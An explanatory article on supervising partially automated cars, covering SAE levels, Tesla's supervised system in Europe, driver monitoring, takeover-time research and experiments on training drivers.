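# How people learn to supervise automated vehicles

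## What does it mean to supervise an automated vehicle?

An automated vehicle steers, accelerates and brakes by itself for some or all of a trip. In nearly all automated cars that private buyers can own, a person is still responsible. That person, the supervisor, has to watch the road, judge whether the car is driving properly and take over when it is not. The supervisor may have nothing to do for an hour and then have to act within a second or two. Pilots and plant operators had similar jobs decades before motorists did, but their employers selected and trained them. Greatbatch, Young and colleagues (2025) report in *Driving with Partial Driving Automation Systems* that most motorists learn the job mainly by trial and error.

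### One ordinary trip

In 2026, soon after Slovenia allowed the system Tesla then called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a reporter for the newspaper Slovenske novice took an uneventful drive in his family's Tesla. He chose a destination on the screen and pressed the small scroll wheel on the right of the steering wheel. The car pulled away and merged into traffic. His job was to keep his hands on the wheel or on his thighs, and his right foot near the pedals.

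The car responded to traffic lights and signs, slowed for speed bumps and when another car pulled out ahead, signalled, and changed lanes. The driver had to watch the same traffic and also monitor the car's behaviour. He could press the accelerator to go a little faster, up to the speed limit, without switching the system off. Pressing the brake or turning the wheel firmly switches it off, and a prompt then appears on the screen for the driver to tell Tesla why. After a stop at a supermarket, the car reversed out of its parking space and drove him to the exit barrier. Near the national border, it warned him that the system did not work in the next country and that he should take control.

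Tesla's system stops for red lights by itself, but *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a chapter of the Model Y owner's manual, makes the driver responsible for deciding whether to stop or continue at a junction. Tesla warns that in rare cases the car may not slow properly for a stop sign or a light, and it tells drivers never to predict where the system will stop. A driver approaching a red light therefore has to decide that the car should brake, check that it is braking, and leave enough distance to brake manually if it isn't.

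The reporter never had to intervene. He wrote that all the stress came from his sitting nervously the whole way, ready to intervene, and he conceded that the car followed the rules better than he does. One uneventful drive is almost no evidence of how safe the system is, but it gives a fair picture of what supervising it is like when nothing goes wrong.

In a takeover, control passes from the car to the person, either because the car requests it (as at the border) or because the person starts it. A silent failure is harder to handle because the car gives no alert and the supervisor has to detect the failure unaided. In 2025, the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, opened an investigation after six reports of crashes in which a Tesla with the system engaged had run a red light. According to *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer* (Osmonbekov,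 2026), the investigators want to know whether the drivers had any warning, or enough time to respond.

Most systems of this type do less than Tesla's. They combine adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and a gap to the car ahead, with lane centering, which steers between the lane markings. *ADAS and Automated Driving* (Moore, 2025) notes that the driver must still handle traffic lights, which the cruise control typically does not respond to, and steer where there are no lane markings, for example across an intersection. With such a system, the reporter would have driven through town himself and used it on the motorway, where he would still have had to be ready to take over without warning.

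### Who has to watch

SAE International, a standards body for engineers, sorts driving automation into six levels in its standard J3016. The standard is useful to a supervisor for the duties it assigns at each level.

| Level | What the car does | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or brakes briefly in an emergency | Drive |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Do the other half and watch the road |
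| 2 (partial automation) | Steers and controls speed | Watch the road at all times and step in unasked |
| 3 (conditional automation) | Drives, in set conditions | Be ready to take over when the car asks |
| 4 | Drives in set conditions, and stops safely by itself if it cannot go on | Nothing, while those conditions hold |
| 5 | Drives wherever a person could | Nothing |

A higher level of automation does not mean a more capable car. Tesla's system handles city streets, roundabouts and car parks, but it is Level 2 because the driver must watch throughout. Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, as offered in the United States in 2025, worked only on certified roads and under specific conditions, but it was Level 3 because the driver could look away within those conditions.

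At Level 3, the user may stop watching the road but must stay awake, in the seat and able to respond. When the car issues a request to take over, the user has little time to work out what the traffic is doing and act sensibly. United Nations Regulation No. 157, which covers Level 3 lane-keeping systems, ordinarily requires the car to wait at least ten seconds after the request before it starts to stop by itself. A Level 2 driver should in principle not need this time, having watched all along, but may also get no request.

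Supervising a Level 2 system hardly differs from ordinary driving in law. The driver of a car with assistance features generally has the same responsibilities as the driver of a car without them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2025). Greatbatch and colleagues hold that the technology nonetheless fundamentally changes the driver's engagement with the car and the road. Most of the trouble arises because drivers keep their legal duties but can lose the activity that made them carry those duties out. Steering forces a driver to look at the road, and without it he has to remember to look.

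### Four kinds of supervisor

The most common supervisor of an automated vehicle, by far, is the private driver of a Level 2 car. Nobody selects these drivers for the job, and in many places nobody checks that they understand it. Dutch Tesla owners, however, must pass a tutorial and quiz before they first switch the system on, The Next Web (2026) reported.

The user of a Level 3 car is also a private motorist, who has a lighter duty for most of the trip but must act at short notice at the end.

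Test operators sit behind the wheel of a vehicle that a company is still developing. The company may intend the vehicle to drive with nobody in it one day, but until then the operator watches the road as a Level 2 driver would. Operators are paid to do this for whole shifts, in vehicles that are being tested to find their faults.

Remote assistants work from a desk. When a driverless vehicle meets a situation it cannot resolve, such as a lorry blocking its lane, it sends a request to an assistant, who looks at the camera images and answers a question or suggests a path. The vehicle usually still steers and brakes itself. Like a Level 3 user, the assistant waits to be called on, but has not seen the journey so far and cannot feel the vehicle move.

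### How the car checks on the person

Drivers' attention lapses, so most Level 2 cars check whether the driver is paying attention. Older designs sense whether the driver's hands put a little force on the steering wheel. Newer ones add a cabin camera that tracks the driver's eyes or head. When the sensors suggest that the driver has stopped paying attention, the car gives a reminder, and the reminders get louder if the driver ignores them.

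According to Tesla's early 2026 manual for Australia, the screen shows a warning when the driver repeatedly looks away and a message when the camera detects a handheld device. If the camera cannot see the driver's hands and arms clearly, the screen shows a prompt to apply slight force to the wheel. A driver who ignores a series of escalating warnings cannot use the system for the rest of the trip, which Tesla calls a strikeout. If the driver does not then steer, the car sounds a continuous chime, turns on its hazard lights and slows to a stop.

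How quickly a system should respond to inattention is a matter of judgement. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American car insurers, rates systems on this. According to Moore, it expects a warning through two senses, such as sight and sound, within 10 to 15 seconds of inattention, and a third kind of signal or a slowing of the car within 20 to 30. By 35 seconds the car should have begun to slow to a stop or a crawl. Even if the first warning comes after 10 seconds, a car at a motorway speed of 120 km/h will have travelled more than 300 metres unsupervised.

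Some cars also penalize misuse with a lockout, a period in which the driver cannot switch the automation back on. In the Australian manual, five strikeouts lead to a one-week suspension, and a strikeout is removed after three and a half days without another. The Slovenian reporter's car instead rated his attention as high, medium or low after each trip, and five low ratings would have suspended his use of the system for ten days. Tesla does not count a takeover by the driver as misuse, which is sensible because drivers who feared a penalty for intervening would intervene less.

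All these devices measure the position of eyes, heads and hands. A driver can point his eyes at the road and think about dinner.

### Where the system works, and how it changes

Makers design each system for particular roads, speeds, weather and traffic, which are called its operating conditions. Level 2 systems typically suit motorways and similar roads without junctions. Tesla recommends its simpler Autosteer for multi-lane roads with clear markings and Full Self-Driving (Supervised) for any road, but the latter still has limits, which are harder to see. It depends on clean cameras, for instance, and Asianet Newsable's *Tesla FSD Gets Green Light In Finland* reported a warning from Jukka Juhola of the Finnish transport agency Traficom that snow, slush or dirt on them may restrict the system. Slush is a harder limit for a supervisor than a border because it builds up gradually, whereas the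 car can use its map to warn of a border in good time.

The system can also change after the owner has bought the car. Tesla sends software updates over the air, and an update may remove a familiar weakness or change how the car behaves at a junction the driver thought he understood. In Europe in the autumn of 2026, under pressure from regulators, Tesla renamed the product Tesla Assisted Driving and reduced how far above the speed limit drivers could set the car, from 50% to 10% (Jakobi, 2026, *Tesla Assisted Driving*). It also required drivers to hold the wheel above 130 km/h and made some attention warnings come earlier. A European owner who had learned the system in May therefore had to relearn parts of it by December.

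Advice meant for American drivers, such as a video about what the car can do, may also be wrong for a driver in Ljubljana. The RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, says the European and American versions are not comparable. European authorities test each update before Tesla can ship it, according to TechCentral.ie's *Tesla’s Christmas wish*, whereas no American authority approves driver-assistance software in advance.

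### Bainbridge's ironies

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge published "Ironies of Automation", a paper about process plants and flight decks that researchers who study automated cars still cite often. Bainbridge argued that designers see human operators as unreliable and try to replace them, but can automate only the tasks they know how to specify. The operator has to monitor the machine and do an arbitrary collection of remaining tasks, including those that were too hard to automate and cases the designer didn't foresee.

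Bainbridge also argues that manual skill fades without use, as does the ability to recall knowledge about the process quickly. An operator who used to run the plant by hand and now watches it may have become a beginner again without noticing. Yet he takes over when something is wrong and the task demands more skill than usual. He also needs a current picture of what the process is doing, which people build over time by controlling the process.

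Bainbridge cited experiments in which even motivated people could not maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. An alarm can alert them to problems, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Requiring operators to keep a log does not solve the problem, she observed, because people can copy down numbers without taking them in. Similarly, a driver could respond to a modern car's attention reminder without taking in what is happening on the road.

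She concluded that the best automatic systems, those that rarely need intervention, may require the most operator training because their operators get so little practice on the job. She also concluded that the first generation of supervisors relies on skills learned through manual control, which the next generation may never acquire.

Bainbridge's argument fits cars imperfectly. A road gives a driver more to watch than a steady dial gives an operator, and most owners of Level 2 cars still drive by hand for part of the week, so they get less practice but don't lose it entirely. However, Bainbridge wrote about trained staff who often had minutes to diagnose a fault, while a motorist has seconds and no colleague to call. Her paper does not settle whether drivers lose skill, which has to be measured. Her point about leftover tasks needs no experiment, though, and marketing can make the problem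 worse. Tesla has promoted its system to older people with a video of a 93-year-old driver. Brian White, a personal injury lawyer, told Osmonbekov that the people who would gain most from a car that drives itself are often the least able to supervise one. Personal injury lawyers have an interest in saying so, but his reasoning matches Bainbridge's.

### How common the job has become

The best American figures on how many vehicles have Level 2 automation come from the Highway Loss Data Institute's *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2024). About 5% of registered vehicles in 2023 had adaptive cruise control with lane centering, which is effectively Level 2. The feature was standard on 23% of new model series that year and optional on another 31%, up from 2% and 9% in model year 2017.

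The gap between 5% and 54% exists mostly because Americans keep their cars for a long time (the average age is 12.8 years), many buyers decline the option, and the count of series gives a slow-selling saloon the same weight as a best-selling pickup. The institute estimated the 5% partly from the records of 13 manufacturers. A newer forecast from 2025, cited by the National Safety Council, puts the share at 24% by 2029, nearly five times the 2023 level. These figures don't measure how often drivers switch the feature on. They also count vehicles, and one car may have several drivers who each need to learn.

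Tesla's system is a small part of that total, but its supervisors must oversee it on the widest range of roads. In April 2026, Tesla's *The Future of Transport* listed the system as available in the United States (including Puerto Rico), Canada, Mexico, China, South Korea, Australia, New Zealand and the Netherlands. EVwire noted in June that the Chinese approval was only partial.

Tesla's FSD was first approved in Europe on 10 April 2026, when the RDW granted it a type approval, the official permission that a vehicle part needs before sale. The approval was provisional and valid only in the Netherlands, but other countries could then recognise it. *Italy Becomes the 12th European Country to Approve Tesla’s FSD* (Herger, 2026) reports that Lithuania, Estonia, Denmark, Belgium, Slovenia, Czechia, Croatia, Slovakia, Latvia and Finland had done so by mid-November, and that Italy then became the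 twelfth country, including the Netherlands. Germany and France had not recognised the approval.

RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* reports that by June, nearly 40,000 Dutch Teslas had covered about 24 million kilometres with the software "without any relevant incidents", or some 600 kilometres per car. The RDW did not explain there what would make an incident relevant, and fatal crashes are so rare on Dutch roads that one would expect none from ordinary drivers over 24 million kilometres either. Within about ten weeks of the approval, tens of thousands of people had taken on the job of supervising the software.

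As of early December 2026, a committee of EU member states is considering whether to allow the system throughout the EU and may vote on 15 December. Approval requires the votes of at least 15 of the 27 states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. If the proposal fails, the Dutch approval lapses after six months, and the national approvals that depend on it end too.

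## What must a supervisor be able to do that a driver need not?

The Dutch owners who began supervising their Teslas in April 2026 already held driving licences, and much of what they had learned to get them still applies. In *Challenges for automated vehicle driver training*, Merriman, Plant and colleagues tried to work out how much. They read 68 papers on training people to drive ordinary cars and sorted what the trainers hoped to improve into eight themes: workload, speed of processing, attitudes and personality, situation awareness (perceiving what is around the car, understanding it and projecting what will happen next), attention and memory, procedural skills such as steering and braking, hazard perception, and mental models (people's working ideas of the road and the car). They then read 26 papers on training people to use driving automation and found the same eight themes. The only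 one they had to add was trust. Drivers who do all the braking themselves have no reason to wonder whether the car will brake, and trust came up in none of the 68 papers on ordinary driving but in 21 of the 26 on automation.

The two sets of papers connect the themes differently, though. In the work on ordinary driving, the most common connection, made in 34 papers, is from attention and memory to hazard perception, often because trainers taught people where to look and then found them better at spotting hazards. None of the 26 automation papers makes that connection. Their most common one, made in 23 papers, is from the driver's mental model to procedural skills. These counts show what researchers had chosen to study by October 2019, which may not be what matters most on the road. But they suggest that researchers saw supervision mainly as a problem of understanding the machine, and assumed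 that a licensed driver would keep watching the traffic.

An American list from the same period has a similar slant. Manser, Noble and colleagues (2019), in *Driver Training Research and Guidelines for Automated Vehicle Technology*, set out what drivers of Level 2 cars should learn under five headings:

- the purpose of the system, with its risks and benefits
- the levels of automation, and what each leaves to the driver
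- the transition between automated and manual driving, including what to do in a malfunction
- the location of the sensors, cameras and other components
- the limitations of each function.

They think the differences between the levels are probably the most important item, because a driver who changes cars, or switches off one function in the same car, can lose track of what he is responsible for. Four of the five headings cover knowledge that a written quiz could test, and only the transition is something a driver has to do. Sustained watching has no heading of its own. SWOV, the Dutch road-safety research institute, includes it in a shorter list of mode awareness, calibrated trust and due attention, and adds that drivers must retain their driving skills.

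Combining these lists, and dividing the transition into its steps, gives seven skills.

| Skill | Example on the road | What carries over from ordinary driving |
|---|---|---|
| Sustained watching | An hour into a motorway journey, the driver is still checking the traffic several cars ahead | Knowing where to look, but not keeping it up with nothing to steer |
| Predicting the automation's next move | The lane splits at an exit, and the driver expects the car to follow the wrong line | Predicting other road users; nobody had to predict their own car |
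| Mode awareness | The driver brakes to let a van in, and remembers that this has switched off the cruise control | Very little, except for people who have used cruise control |
| Recognising the edge of the operating conditions | Spray from a lorry hides the lane markings, and the driver takes the wheel before the car loses them | Caution in bad weather, though a camera and an eye fail in different conditions |
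| Calibrated trust | The driver relaxes a little in steady traffic and covers the brake on seeing a stationary queue | Almost nothing |
| Deciding to intervene without being asked | A car in the next lane drifts across, and the automation has not slowed | Hazard perception, but the driver must also judge whether the car is already responding |
| Regaining stable control | The driver takes the wheel in a bend and corrects the line without swerving | Most of it, though an ordinary driver is already steering when the trouble starts |

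### Watching with nothing to do

People are poor at watching for something that rarely happens. Their attention declines as the task goes on, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Merriman and colleagues attribute this decline to boredom, fatigue and mind-wandering, and cite evidence that it slows reactions. They also review a driving experiment by Carsten and colleagues (2012), which compared cars with no automation, cars that automated either steering or speed, and cars that automated both. Drivers paid less attention to the road and traffic with each increase in automation.

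The evidence on workload is more mixed. Merriman and colleagues also cite studies in which automation left drivers with more attention for the road, which might help them respond better to a pedestrian or an obstacle. Other researchers found that having to monitor both the car and the road increased mental workload. These findings can all be true. Automation takes over some of the work, and a driver may use the spare capacity to look further ahead or to think about something else. A driver who is fresh and interested in the system probably uses more of it to look ahead than one making the same commute for the two-hundredth time.

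Drivers have less reason to watch a car that makes a mistake every few months than one that makes a mistake every few kilometres, so a better system may make watching harder. A sensible driver therefore treats watching as a task with specific things to do, such as checking the mirrors and considering what each nearby vehicle might do next. Ordinary drivers learn to do this as part of hazard perception.

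Level 3 users have no legal duty to watch the road, so the vigilance decrement matters less legally for them. Merriman and colleagues still recommend that they check the automation regularly, because a user who has not looked at the road for twenty minutes has more to work out when the car prompts them to take over.

### Knowing what the car will do

Four of the seven skills (prediction, mode awareness, recognising the system's limits and calibrated trust) depend on the driver's mental model of the system. According to Merriman and colleagues, these models are often poor. Some drivers think the automation is infallible and fail to take over when they should, while others think it is unreliable and leave it off where it would have worked. The first error is more dangerous in a Level 2 car.

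Calibrated trust therefore has to vary with the situation. A driver may have good reason to trust a car to stay in its lane on a straight motorway, but none to trust it to respond to a stationary lorry around a bend. Drivers need to know the exceptions and notice when one is coming up. Manser and colleagues describe some that drivers can learn in advance, such as the limitations of adaptive cruise control on winding and hilly roads. They also want drivers to know where the cameras and sensors are, because a blocked one may produce inaccurate information.

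Mode awareness is difficult because the driver's own actions change the mode, and the same action can have different effects in different cars. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, a study of takeovers on real roads, Wang and Zhou (2026) note that braking commonly switches off the speed control, whereas pressing the accelerator may either override the system temporarily or switch it off. The driver can also end the automation with a button. A driver who presses the accelerator to pass a lorry must know whether he has overridden the system or switched it off. Otherwise, he may wait for the car to slow down for the next lorry when the system is no longer on.

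Knowing the automation's limits does not prepare a supervisor for every failure, because the car may fail to detect something it normally detects. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, tested whether a display could help with such failures. In a simulator, 48 experienced drivers each faced six hazards to which the automation did not respond. Three were in plain view, such as a pedestrian crossing against a red light. The other three were hidden at first, such as a pedestrian behind a roadside advertising board. The driver could see the board from about 60 metres away and might take it as a cue.

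Some drivers had no display. For others, the windscreen showed boxes around the objects the car had detected, a green line for its planned path, or both. In a failure, the pedestrian had no box, or the green line ran through him. The boxes improved situation awareness the most, and this appeared to explain part of the improvement in takeovers. The planned path increased trust the most. In an experiment about a failing car, more trust is a doubtful benefit unless drivers also learn when to withdraw it. The result for the boxes is more useful. It suggests that a car is hard to predict partly because drivers cannot see what it has missed.

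### Deciding to brake when the car has not

Suppose an automated car is travelling at 110 km/h (30.6 m/s) towards a stationary car in its lane. Its stopping distance is the square of its speed divided by twice the braking rate, so if the automation normally brakes at a gentle 3 m/s², it must start about 156 metres away. The supervisor can brake harder, at 7 m/s², and stop within 67 metres, but if he needs 1.5 seconds to react, the car travels another 46 metres first. He must therefore decide to brake by the time the stationary car is about 113 metres away. The car covers the 43 metres between these two points in 1.4 seconds, which is all the time he has to notice that the automation has not started braking.

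With *v* for the speed, *a* for the automation's braking rate, *b* for the person's and *r* for the reaction time, the time for noticing is

*v*/(2*a*) − *v*/(2*b*) − *r* = 5.1 − 2.2 − 1.5 = 1.4 seconds.

The calculation assumes a dry, level road, immediate and constant full braking, and a stop just short of the other vehicle's bumper. It leaves out swerving and automatic emergency braking, either of which might prevent a collision. It also assumes, optimistically, that the supervisor is looking at the road and knows where the automation should start braking. If he takes 2.5 seconds to react, he has only 0.4 seconds to notice that it hasn't.

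The supervisor has less time at lower speeds to see whether the car will brake. He has about 1.9 seconds at 130 km/h, 0.6 seconds at 80 km/h and none at 50 km/h. Braking distances shrink with the square of the speed, so the time he gains by braking harder than the automation shrinks too, while his reaction time stays the same. At 50 km/h the automation would start braking 32 metres away, but the supervisor needs 35 metres to react and stop. With these figures, a supervisor below about 57 km/h cannot wait to see whether the car brakes. He has to intervene on suspicion, or keep his foot over the brake so that he reacts faster, and he will sometimes override a car that was about to brake anyway.

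An ordinary driver who sees the same stationary car starts to slow down without needing to diagnose anything. The supervisor sees it just as early but has a reason to wait before braking.

Experiments on silent failures confirm that this waiting delays drivers' responses. Wang and colleagues, who tested the windscreen displays, summarise two earlier experiments. Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues found that drivers braked later after a silent failure than in manual driving. Louw and colleagues found that when lane keeping failed silently, drivers who were busy with another task responded more slowly and left their lane more often.

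The most detailed measurements of how people notice a steering failure come from Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*. Twenty staff and students at the University of Leeds rode in a simulated car that took tight bends at about 29 km/h. A few seconds into each trial, the researchers added a constant error to the steering, and the car began to drift. It would have left the lane 2.2 seconds later in the most severe failure and 19.5 seconds later in the mildest. The volunteers took over by pulling a paddle behind the steering wheel. In some trials they also had to listen for target letters in a stream of spoken letters, which added mental load without requiring them to look away.

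They left the road in only 0.25% of trials. But when a milder failure gave them more time, they used most of it to react. For every additional second before the car would cross the edge, they reacted about 0.64 seconds later, gaining only 0.36 seconds of margin. The listening task delayed their reactions by about another tenth of a second. Differences between trials by the same person accounted for 61% of the variation in responses, and differences between people for 35%. If that holds for larger groups, an employer or licensing authority could not solve the problem by selecting people with fast reactions, because those people are sometimes slow too.

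Mole and colleagues then used their results to estimate what would happen on faster roads if a car stopped turning in a bend. On a rural road with a 500-metre radius, at 60 mph, the car would leave its lane within 1.6 seconds. On a typical motorway bend at 70 mph, it would take 2.7 seconds. If drivers had 2 seconds before the car left its lane, the model predicts that they would fail to keep it in the lane 1.3% of the time, or 4.4% with the listening task. People respond roughly one second more slowly when a takeover surprises them, and adding that delay raises the predicted failure rate to more than 75% on both roads.

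The 75% is extrapolated from a slow simulated car and depends on how much time the researchers assumed a driver needs to turn the car back. The simulator also lacked motion and engine noise, which might have helped drivers notice the failure. But most of the other simplifications made the task easier than it would be on the road. Drivers met a failure in every one of 192 trials, while the owner of a reliable car may drive for a year before the first one. They also had no other traffic and hardly anything else to look at. The finding that a small delay steeply raises the risk is firmer than the exact percentage.

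### How long a takeover takes

Researchers have measured takeover times far more often in response to a request than after a silent failure. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) compiled 520 average times from 129 studies, almost all of which used simulators. Each time ran from the request, or from the critical event if there was no request, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reports that these averages had a mean of 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

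Differences in human reflexes alone can't explain such a range. The longest average came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. In another, people who had to brake at a bright red stop sign took 0.87 seconds. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took over faster when the situation was urgent, when they had already taken over in the same experiment, and when the request came as a sound or vibration and not only as a light. They were slower when they were holding a device or doing a task that needed their eyes. Age made no consistent difference.

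Drivers also tend to take over more slowly when they have more time. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) reviewed 25 studies and found that drivers with 3 seconds to take over did so in 1.14 seconds on average, whereas drivers with 7 seconds took 3.04. Wang and Zhou report that Eriksson and Stanton recorded takeover times from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds in non-critical situations. A driver who takes 25 seconds when nothing is wrong may be finishing something else first, so he would not necessarily need that long in an emergency. Zhang and colleagues call for research that separates the ability to take over from the motivation to do so.

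Average takeover times hide the few drivers who take much longer than the rest and pull the mean above the median. These drivers matter for safety. *Transition from automated to manual driving* (Martens and Zhang, 2020), a presentation by two of the people behind the 129-study analysis, states, "Collisions are outliers in the TOT distribution" (TOT is takeover time). An average of under three seconds does not show that the ten seconds in the United Nations rules for Level 3 are enough for the slowest driver. It is also of little use for predicting how a Level 2 driver will respond, since that driver may get no takeover request.

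Simulator times also do not transfer directly to the road. Liang and colleagues calculate a mean of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 real-car takeovers that four manufacturers had recorded, less than half the figure from the literature. The manufacturers' averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, so the result depends heavily on the choice of cars, drivers and situations.

### Why a fast takeover may be a bad one

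Takeover time measures when a driver first acts, but not whether the action was right. Drivers put their hands back on the wheel largely by reflex, and Liang and colleagues cite research in which the time this took hardly varied between situations. Understanding the traffic takes longer, and the time depends on how dense the traffic is. In one experiment they list, young drivers who were not on the phone took over in 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic. A phone conversation added less than 0.4 seconds.

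A driver taking over from automation can start steering before he knows what is beside him. He might look up, see a stationary car ahead and pull into the next lane just as a motorcyclist is about to pass. A driver who spends an extra second braking in his own lane and checking the mirror would record a slower takeover but avoid the risk of hitting the motorcyclist. Liang and colleagues conclude from their review of 100 articles that drivers with very little time take over sooner, but also overreact and perform worse. More time helps up to a point, but if the request comes far too early, drivers may take it for a false alarm, and some may ignore it.

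Whether a reaction is fast enough also depends on the situation. Two seconds is soon enough if the car is drifting slowly across a wide lane, but too late if it has stopped turning in a rural bend. Mole and colleagues therefore measured the time left before the car would cross the edge of the lane, as well as the time since the failure. Drivers doing the listening task corrected later, and they steered about 12% less when the same amount of time was left.

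A driver may also have to work against the car to regain control. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control over Partially Automated Driving* (2026), George, Suryana and colleagues asked 24 drivers to overtake slower traffic on a simulated country road while the automation helped to steer. In every automated trial, the automation followed a path that would have hit a motorcyclist, and only the driver could prevent the crash. In one version, the driver and the automation both steered throughout. In the other, the automation gave way once the driver pushed the wheel hard enough, and gradually resumed steering after the driver had let go for more than a second. Drivers felt less in control when the car resisted them or seemed to intend something else. The more their steering forces conflicted with the automation's, the less they felt that the car understood them.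 The steering system was deliberately simple, and the researchers treat the results as preliminary. But the results suggest that a supervisor needs to feel when the automation has stopped steering and when it is about to resume, a skill that manual driving does not teach.

### Takeovers on real roads

Wang and Zhou analysed real-road takeovers from ADAS-TO, their dataset of 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 car models. Each takeover has a 20-second clip combining video of the road ahead with records of the pedals, the steering and the automation's status. About 60% of the clips show a turn, a lane change or a stop for a light or sign. In most of these, the drivers had presumably planned to take over because the system could not do what they wanted. This evidence suggests that recognising the limits of the system's operating conditions is a routine part of supervising and usually undramatic.

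Wang and Zhou set those clips aside and examined 6,206 takeovers in which the car was keeping its lane or following another vehicle. In 65.6% of the cases where the driver braked or steered, the driver began to do so before the system disengaged. The median lead was only 0.08 seconds, and pressing the brake is one of the usual ways to switch the system off, so the percentage largely reflects the order in which the car registers the two events rather than the driver's foresight. It does show that a person can already be intervening while the screen still shows that the automation is on.

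The danger rarely ended when the driver took over. Time to collision is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. In 2,031 cases the gap was still closing when the system disengaged, and in 78.5% of these, time to collision fell lower in the next five seconds than it had in the five seconds before. In takeovers that involved braking, average time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after the driver had control. Half of the conflicts with a closing gap had eased after about 2.1 seconds, and roughly three quarters had eased within five.

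This doesn't mean the drivers made things worse. If neither vehicle changes speed, the time to collision falls by one second every second, and it keeps falling until the brakes have slowed the car enough. It will therefore drop further for almost anyone who takes over while closing on another vehicle. Wang and Zhou point out that their data cannot establish what would have happened if the automation had stayed on. Supervisors need to act earlier than feels necessary, because the first press of the pedal does not restore the gap.

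They also found a clue to what prompts people to intervene. They estimated how a person would have handled the seconds before a takeover from how drivers braked after it. Drivers were more likely to take over when the car was closing in faster, relative to the gap, than this model of human braking predicted. Supervisors may be comparing the car's driving with how they would drive. Including this comparison improved predictions of takeovers only slightly, so it can't be the whole explanation.

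A closer review of 749 safety-critical takeovers comes nearest to showing silent failures in everyday traffic. In 323 of them, the car was rapidly approaching a vehicle ahead. In 97 of those 323, the vehicle ahead was visible in the video but missing, late or wrong in the car's recorded data. The recordings don't show which component was responsible, or whether the factory system had the same error in its own data.

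Wang and Zhou collected the sample with equipment based on openpilot, open-source driver-assistance software that enthusiasts install in their own cars. In about a third of the clips openpilot was driving, and in the rest it only recorded while the manufacturer's system drove. The data can therefore show how takeovers unfold in real traffic across many makes of car, which no simulator can, but they represent the average owner poorly. People who fit such equipment and volunteer their recordings are probably more interested in the technology than most owners, some contributed far more recordings than others, and most of the driving took place in North America.

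The clips contain no view of the driver, so they cannot show whether he was looking at the road before he acted. They also give no rate of takeovers or errors per kilometre. Because every clip is centred on a takeover, they leave out the times when a supervisor should have taken over but didn't.

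## Can the skills be taught before people use the system?

Shaw, Large and Burnett (2020), in *Driver Training for Future Automated Vehicles*, interviewed ten experienced drivers and driving instructors about the skills people would need in a Level 3 car. None of them could name a new skill, and they thought that drivers' present skills would probably be enough and that a manufacturer or dealer could explain the controls. They did want to change how drivers behave and what drivers expect of the car. But even the instructors misjudged what such cars could do and how demanding they would be for a driver, so the interviewees' opinion is weak evidence that there are no new skills to teach.

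Training before first use might change what drivers know about the system, how they take over from it, or how well they keep watching it over long periods. Training that improves one of these may not improve the others, so a driver who can pass a quiz on the sensors may still look at his phone when he should be supervising.

Four experiments between them cover manuals, videos, demonstrations, multimedia courses, a takeover routine and lessons in a moving car.

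| Experiment | Drivers | Training compared | Outcomes | Delay before testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manser and colleagues, simulator | 30, aged 55 and over | No training; a video; an instructor's demonstration | Following distance, glances, mental effort | None (same session) |
| Manser and colleagues, test track | 40, aged 18–25 or 55–75 | Part of a Tesla manual; an interactive multimedia course | Quiz, glances away from the road, trust | None (same two-hour visit) |
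| Shaw and colleagues, simulator | 24, aged 21–59 | A manual; a narrated course with a takeover routine | Mirror checks, noticing a hazard, control of the car | None (same one-hour visit) |
| Greatbatch and colleagues, public road | 61, aged 25–55 | A video; interactive lessons; a flip-book for everyone | Whether drivers used the lessons, and how much they used the automation | No test of learning |

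### What drivers know

In the test-track experiment, 20 people read the pages on cruise control and Autosteer in the manual of a 2016 Tesla Model S. Another 20 took a multimedia course that covered the same topics and had them operate the controls as they went. Both groups studied in the parked car, then drove six laps of a closed road at up to 35 mph with a researcher beside them. They used the automation on half of the laps.

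The multimedia course's one clear advantage over the manual was in teaching drivers which sensors lane keeping depends on. The odds that a driver could name them all were about three times as high after the course, although the margin of error ran from almost no difference to a factor of eight. Manser and colleagues found no difference between the groups in behaviour or attitudes, but with 20 drivers in each group, they had a good chance of detecting only a large difference.

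Neither group learned the system's limits well. Right after the training, only four of the 40 drivers could identify every situation in which the cruise control might not work as expected, and after the drive only two could. For lane keeping, only one driver could do so each time. The quiz gave no credit for partly correct answers, so many drivers may have known most of the limits. But on a seven-point scale, drivers' average rating of their own familiarity with vehicle automation rose from about 3.5 after the training to about 5 after the drive, even though their knowledge did not improve. A driver who feels surer of the system without knowing it better has less reason to watch for its limits.

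The younger and older drivers had all just studied how the car worked, yet the younger drivers still looked away from the road for longer when it was steering. During a distracting task, their glances away averaged 1.53 seconds with the automation on and 1.09 seconds with it off. Older drivers showed no such difference. Because the researchers assigned the task, this is a poor measure of what people would do by choice, but it suggests that knowing how a system works and paying attention to the road are separate problems.

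The simulator experiment compared a video, a live demonstration of the same material, and no instruction. No direct comparison between types of training reached statistical significance, although Manser and colleagues had expected the demonstration to work best because drivers could practise what they saw. The results also differed oddly between men and women. Untrained men looked at the touchscreen with the automation's controls 35% of the time, compared with 9% for men who watched the video and 14% for men who had the demonstration. Untrained women looked at it only 3% of the time, and trained women somewhat more. Judging by the reported statistics, this comparison included about 15 people in six subgroups, so two or three unusual drivers could have produced the pattern.

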